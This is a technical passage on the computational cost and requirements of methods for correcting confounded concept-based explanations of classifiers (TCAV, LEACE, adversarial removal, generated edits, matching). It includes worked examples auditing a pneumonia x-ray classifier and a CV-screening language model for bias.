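No published test compares all the corrections on the same data, so the choice among them often depends on how much computation they need and what else they require. To compare the computation, suppose an analyst has a BERT classifier, 5,000 texts and ten yes/no concepts. BERT represents each text as 768 activations. The figures for this example are counts calculated from the steps of each method. Measured run times appear separately, with their sources.

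### Counting the work

The useful unit for measuring computation is the forward pass, which is one run of a text through the network. A pass through BERT takes about 35 billion multiplications for a text of 384 word pieces, the maximum length Feder and colleagues allowed for reviews. Every correction for an existing classifier starts with one pass per text, or 5,000 passes for 5,000 texts.

The linear methods add very little computation. Class averages for ten concepts take 50,000 additions, and the difference between two average activations takes about 4 million per concept. LEACE, the closed-form erasure method, needs the covariance matrix of the activations, which takes about 3 billion multiplications (5,000 × 768²). The matrix depends only on the activations, so it can be computed once for all ten concepts. Decomposing it takes a small multiple of 768³ (0.45 billion) operations. Even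 if that multiple is ten, the total is about a fifth of the work of processing a single text.

Leaving out the covariance matrix would therefore save almost no computation and can change the result. *LEACE* tests this by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE. It rose to 3.24 with a simpler eraser that ignores correlations among the activations. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

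Iterative methods need more computation. Null-space projection took 20 to 300 rounds per concept in the published experiments, so ten concepts would need 200 to 3,000 linear fits. R-LACE was about 100 times slower than LEACE at erasing gender from biographies.

After erasing a concept, the analyst has to run the rest of the network again. If the erasure happens just before the final classifier, this takes very little computation. In an earlier layer, it can take up to 50,000 partial passes for ten concepts, and as many again for a control with random directions. Erasing a concept from every layer also means working through the layers in order, because each erasure changes the input to the next layer. Storing the activations for this took up to 500 GB in the language-model experiments. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but fitting all 12 layers of BERT would then take 66 layer evaluations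 per text instead of 11.

Adversarial training takes much more compute because it changes the encoder separately for each treated concept. Feder and colleagues trained for five rounds over the data. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so each concept needs 5,000 × 5 × 3 = 75,000 passes, and ten concepts need 750,000. They then trained a new classifier on each representation for 50 rounds. Training the classifier takes little compute if the encoder stays frozen and the analyst stores its output, but otherwise it adds 750,000 passes per concept.

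Some of this training may be unnecessary, since the loss for the treated concept usually settled after one or two rounds, but a shorter run still needs a fresh probe afterwards. Tuning would add computation, since trying five strengths of forgetting would multiply the 750,000 passes by five. Feder and colleagues did not tune their settings because they had so many experiments to run.

Generating one edit per text and concept takes 50,000 calls to a language model, followed by 50,000 passes through the classifier. If the language model has 8 billion parameters, reads 384 word pieces and writes as many, each call takes about as much computation as 170 BERT passes. The edits then take as much computation as nearly 9 million BERT passes, about twelve times as much as the adversarial training.

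Estimating an average effect rarely requires all 5,000 texts. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 400 texts give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03, which accounts only for sampling error. Using 400 texts reduces the number of calls to 4,000.

Matching needs one encoder to measure similarity. Training it takes about 15,000 passes per round. Comparing every pair of texts takes about 10 billion multiplications, which is less computation than a single pass. Reusing the matches for a second classifier takes another 5,000 passes.

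For images, a generator replaces the language model. The autoencoder of Goyal and colleagues takes one concept label, so ten concepts could require training ten generators. Their decoder-only estimate also runs the classifier on two generated images for each pair of example and concept, or 100,000 images in all.

### Measured times for concept vectors

TCAV without any correction can also be slow, because its significance test needs hundreds of CAVs per concept. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured how long one CAV takes with the usual linear classifier (a support vector machine) and with a faster method, FastCAV, which subtracts the average activation of all examples from that of the concept examples. The table gives seconds per CAV. The first three rows are for the layer before the output, with 60 concept images and 60 random ones.

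| Network | Activations | FastCAV | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 6.1 | 252.2 |
| DenseNet-121, chest x-rays | four layers | 0.006 | 0.439 |

The researchers computed the CAVs on a machine with 48 processor cores, without using its graphics cards. At the speeds they measured, 500 CAVs for each of ten concepts in ResNet50 would take 19 hours with the support vector machine and 25 minutes with FastCAV. In a smaller rerun, each CAV for ViT-B/16 took 0.005 seconds with FastCAV, 0.15 with ridge regression, 0.85 with a support vector machine and 6.5 with logistic regression. Times vary so much between experiments that only those from the same experiment are comparable.

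With 768 activations instead of 100,000 or more, speed should hardly matter, so the choice depends on the direction each method finds. With equal numbers of concept and random images, FastCAV gives the same direction as the difference between the two averages, so it tilts just as far towards a confounder. FastCAV's vectors also varied less from one set of random images to the next, but a confounded direction can be just as stable. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that "striped" mattered for ladybirds in the later layers of GoogLeNet, and suspect that blades of grass in the photographs were the cause.

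### What each method requires

The table lists each method's requirements and the number of passes it uses. The counts cover all ten concepts and exclude the first 5,000 passes. Each training step counts as three forward passes.

| Method | Extra computing | Concept labels | Confounder labels | Causal assumption | Access to the classifier | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, uncorrected | 5,000 linear fits | Small example sets | No | No confounding | Activations, gradients | None |
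| Two-stage regression | 50,000 additions beyond an ordinary bottleneck | All texts | No | Confounder independent of class | None | Bottleneck |
| Joint regression | 40 million multiplications | All texts | Yes | No other confounders | Activations, gradients | None |
| Orthogonal directions | 300 rounds on stored activations | All texts | Yes, as extra concepts | Perpendicular true directions | Activations, gradients | None |
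| Adversarial removal | 750,000 passes | All texts | Yes, as control concepts | Causal graph | Encoder weights | Ten encoders, eleven classifiers |
| LEACE | Less than one pass, plus reruns | All texts | No | Classifier uses no correlate of the concept | Activations | None |
| Generated edits | 50,000 language-model calls and 50,000 passes | Current values | No, but the prompt names them | Causal graph | Outputs | None |
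| Matching | 15,000 passes per training round | All texts | Yes | Causal graph | Outputs | Similarity encoder |
| Causal proxy | 165,000 passes per training round | All texts | Yes, for sampled pairs | Causal graph | Outputs | Proxy model |

Two-stage regression adds little computation because it changes only the training targets of a bottleneck that the developer would train anyway. Bahadori and Heckerman report no run times. They draw 25 sets of concept values per image at every training step, but these pass only through the label predictor, which has about 250,000 weights, compared with about 60 million in the image network, a ResNet152.

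Labelling can take longer than computing. Ten concepts in 5,000 texts require 50,000 judgements, which take 69 hours at five seconds each. Recording one confounder adds 7 hours, so it is usually more worthwhile than using a more elaborate method to correct for an unrecorded one. Automatic labelling takes less time. For the chest x-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues used a program that finds mentions of concepts in radiologists' reports. Such labels reflect what the radiologist chose to write down, which may depend on the patient's other findings.

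### A decision procedure

The first decision is whether to explain an existing classifier or build an interpretable one. The choice of method then depends on whether the inputs can be edited, whether anyone has recorded the confounder, and whether the confounder is independent of the class.

```
Explain an existing classifier
  inputs can be edited        → edit them and rerun the classifier
  inputs cannot be edited
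    confounder recorded       → match on it, or hold it fixed
                                when estimating the direction
    confounder not recorded   → label it in a random sample

Build an interpretable classifier
  confounder recorded         → balance the training data, or average
                                the concept labels separately for
                                each value of the confounder
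  confounder not recorded
    independent of the class  → two-stage regression
    related to the class      → record it, or drop the concept
```

Editing the input is the first choice for an existing classifier because it keeps the original model and directly measures how its output changes. An input is editable only if the concept can be changed without altering anything else that should stay fixed. Feder and colleagues describe a clinical note in which a doctor's wordy style could influence a classifier. Changing the style would mean rewriting most of the note, and replacing long words with shorter synonyms might change its medical content. A pasted marker or a name on a CV is much easier to change.

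When the inputs can't be edited, the analyst needs a record of the confounder. Matching is the only one of these methods that works with outputs alone. If activations are available, joint regression or stratification can give a corrected direction for TCAV. Both fail if some combination of concept and confounder never occurs, so the analyst should count the examples in each combination before choosing a method.

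Before using two-stage regression for a new bottleneck, the developer can test whether the suspected confounder is independent of the class by labelling it in a small sample. With 200 examples from each of two groups of classes, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points in the confounder's frequency would be clear evidence against independence. Two-stage regression also needs more than two classes, because with only two it can't tell the concepts apart.

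The procedure leaves out adversarial training and linear erasure, which suit a developer who wants a classifier that works without the concept. For that purpose, LEACE is the obvious method to try first because it takes so little compute.

### A medical-image case

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest x-rays. It wants to know whether the classifier relies on consolidation, a part of the lung that has filled with fluid. Patients who are too ill to stand are x-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and they have consolidation more often:

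| | Consolidation | No consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 800 | 1,200 |
| Fixed machine | 300 | 2,700 |

The portable machine took 73% of the images with consolidation but 31% of the others, so an ordinary CAV for consolidation would point partly towards portable images. The hospital's records show which machine took each image, so the confounder is known. But sicker patients have pneumonia more often, so the confounder isn't independent of the diagnosis, which rules out two-stage regression.

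Image editing can handle some parts of the problem. If portable images carry a printed marker, the hospital can cover it in all 2,000 of them and run the classifier again without needing a concept direction. But the machine also changes the patient's position and the contrast of the whole image, and covering the marker doesn't remove those effects. The hospital also can't reliably edit consolidation out of an image of a lung.

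For consolidation, the hospital should therefore compute separate CAVs for the two machines. Ten clinical concepts, two machines and 500 repetitions require 10,000 CAVs. At the speeds measured for the chest x-ray network, computing them would take one minute with FastCAV, 73 minutes with a support vector machine, and almost 18 hours with sparse logistic regression, which took 6.37 seconds per CAV. All three were about equally accurate at recognising the concepts, so there is little reason to choose the slowest. If the CAVs for the two machines point in clearly different directions, the hospital should report the scores separately.

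Matching can provide a second estimate. For each image with consolidation, the hospital finds an image without it that comes from the same machine and shows the same other findings, then subtracts the classifier's output for the second image from its output for the first. If the estimates from matching and the CAVs differ greatly, that would suggest that at least one of them still reflects something else, such as the patient's age.

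Four checks can then reveal remaining errors:

1. For a null concept, the hospital pastes a small grey disc, which no training image contained, into 70% of the test images with consolidation and 30% of the others. Comparing each image with and without the disc should confirm that the classifier ignores it. The corrected method, now holding consolidation fixed, should also find almost no effect. The average derivative is the better measure here, because the TCAV score ignores the derivative's size.
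2. For a known effect, the hospital darkens every image by a fixed amount and records the change in the output. A CAV for darkness, estimated from images that already differ in brightness, should predict the direction of this change.
3. For a fresh probe, it reduces each image to one number, its position along the consolidation CAV, and trains a new classifier to predict the machine from that number. On held-out images that all have consolidation, or all lack it, the probe should do no better than chance. If it does better, the CAV may still contain the confounder, although the network may also represent the two with overlapping directions.
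4. To break the correlation, it draws 300 images from each cell of the table and computes an ordinary CAV from these 1,200. The result should agree with the average of the two separate CAVs, apart from sampling error.

An uncorrected method is likely to fail the disc test, because the disc usually accompanies consolidation.

### A CV-screening case

In the second case, a company uses a hosted language model to sort applicants' personal statements into three levels of quality, and an auditor wants to know whether race affects the scores. The auditor can submit texts and see their scores, but can't access the model's activations or retrain it. This leaves edits, matching and causal proxies. A proxy is the least direct of these because it would have to learn to imitate the screening model.

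The auditor must first decide whether to measure the direct or the total effect of race. The two differ if race influences education and education influences the quality of the statement. Edits suit the direct effect, because the auditor can give instructions to keep education and experience the same. Matching suits the total effect if the auditor matches on confounders but lets education vary. It did better than generated edits on the total effects that Toker and colleagues measured.

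If a name is the only sign of race in a statement, a short program can replace the name without a language model. Names also suggest age and social background, so the auditor should use many names for each group and choose them so that the groups are similar in both. Changing other clues, such as membership of a student association, requires a language model or a human editor.

A pilot with 400 statements requires at most 400 edits and 800 calls to the screening model. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the pilot would detect an average effect of 0.05 but probably not one of 0.01. Estimating the average to within ±0.01 would take about 3,500 statements, so the full set of 5,000 is worth running when small effects matter. The auditor should look at the individual effects as well as the average.

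The same four checks apply, with different materials:

1. For a null concept, the auditor replaces each name with another from the same group, and asks the language model to rewrite some statements without changing any facts. Any consistent change in the score comes from the editing itself. If rewriting alone raises the score, the auditor should compare two rewritten versions, one with the original race and one with the new one.
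2. For a known effect, a program deletes the sentence that mentions a required qualification. The change in the score is then known exactly for each statement, and an estimate from matched statements with and without the qualification should come close to the average.
3. For a fresh probe, the auditor trains new classifiers to predict education, experience and age from unedited statements in which these are independent of race. Their predictions should stay the same after an edit that changes only race. Another probe can try to tell edited statements from originals, since the screening model may react to the same traces of editing.
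4. To break the correlation, the auditor selects equal numbers of statements for every combination of race and education and repeats the matching. For the direct effect, which holds education fixed, the estimates for each level of education should barely change. The overall average may change, because the balanced sample contains a different mix of applicants.

The auditor can also test the whole procedure on the CV data from Toker and colleagues, where the effect of each change is known. This would show whether the edits and matches can detect an effect of race before the auditor applies them to real applicants.
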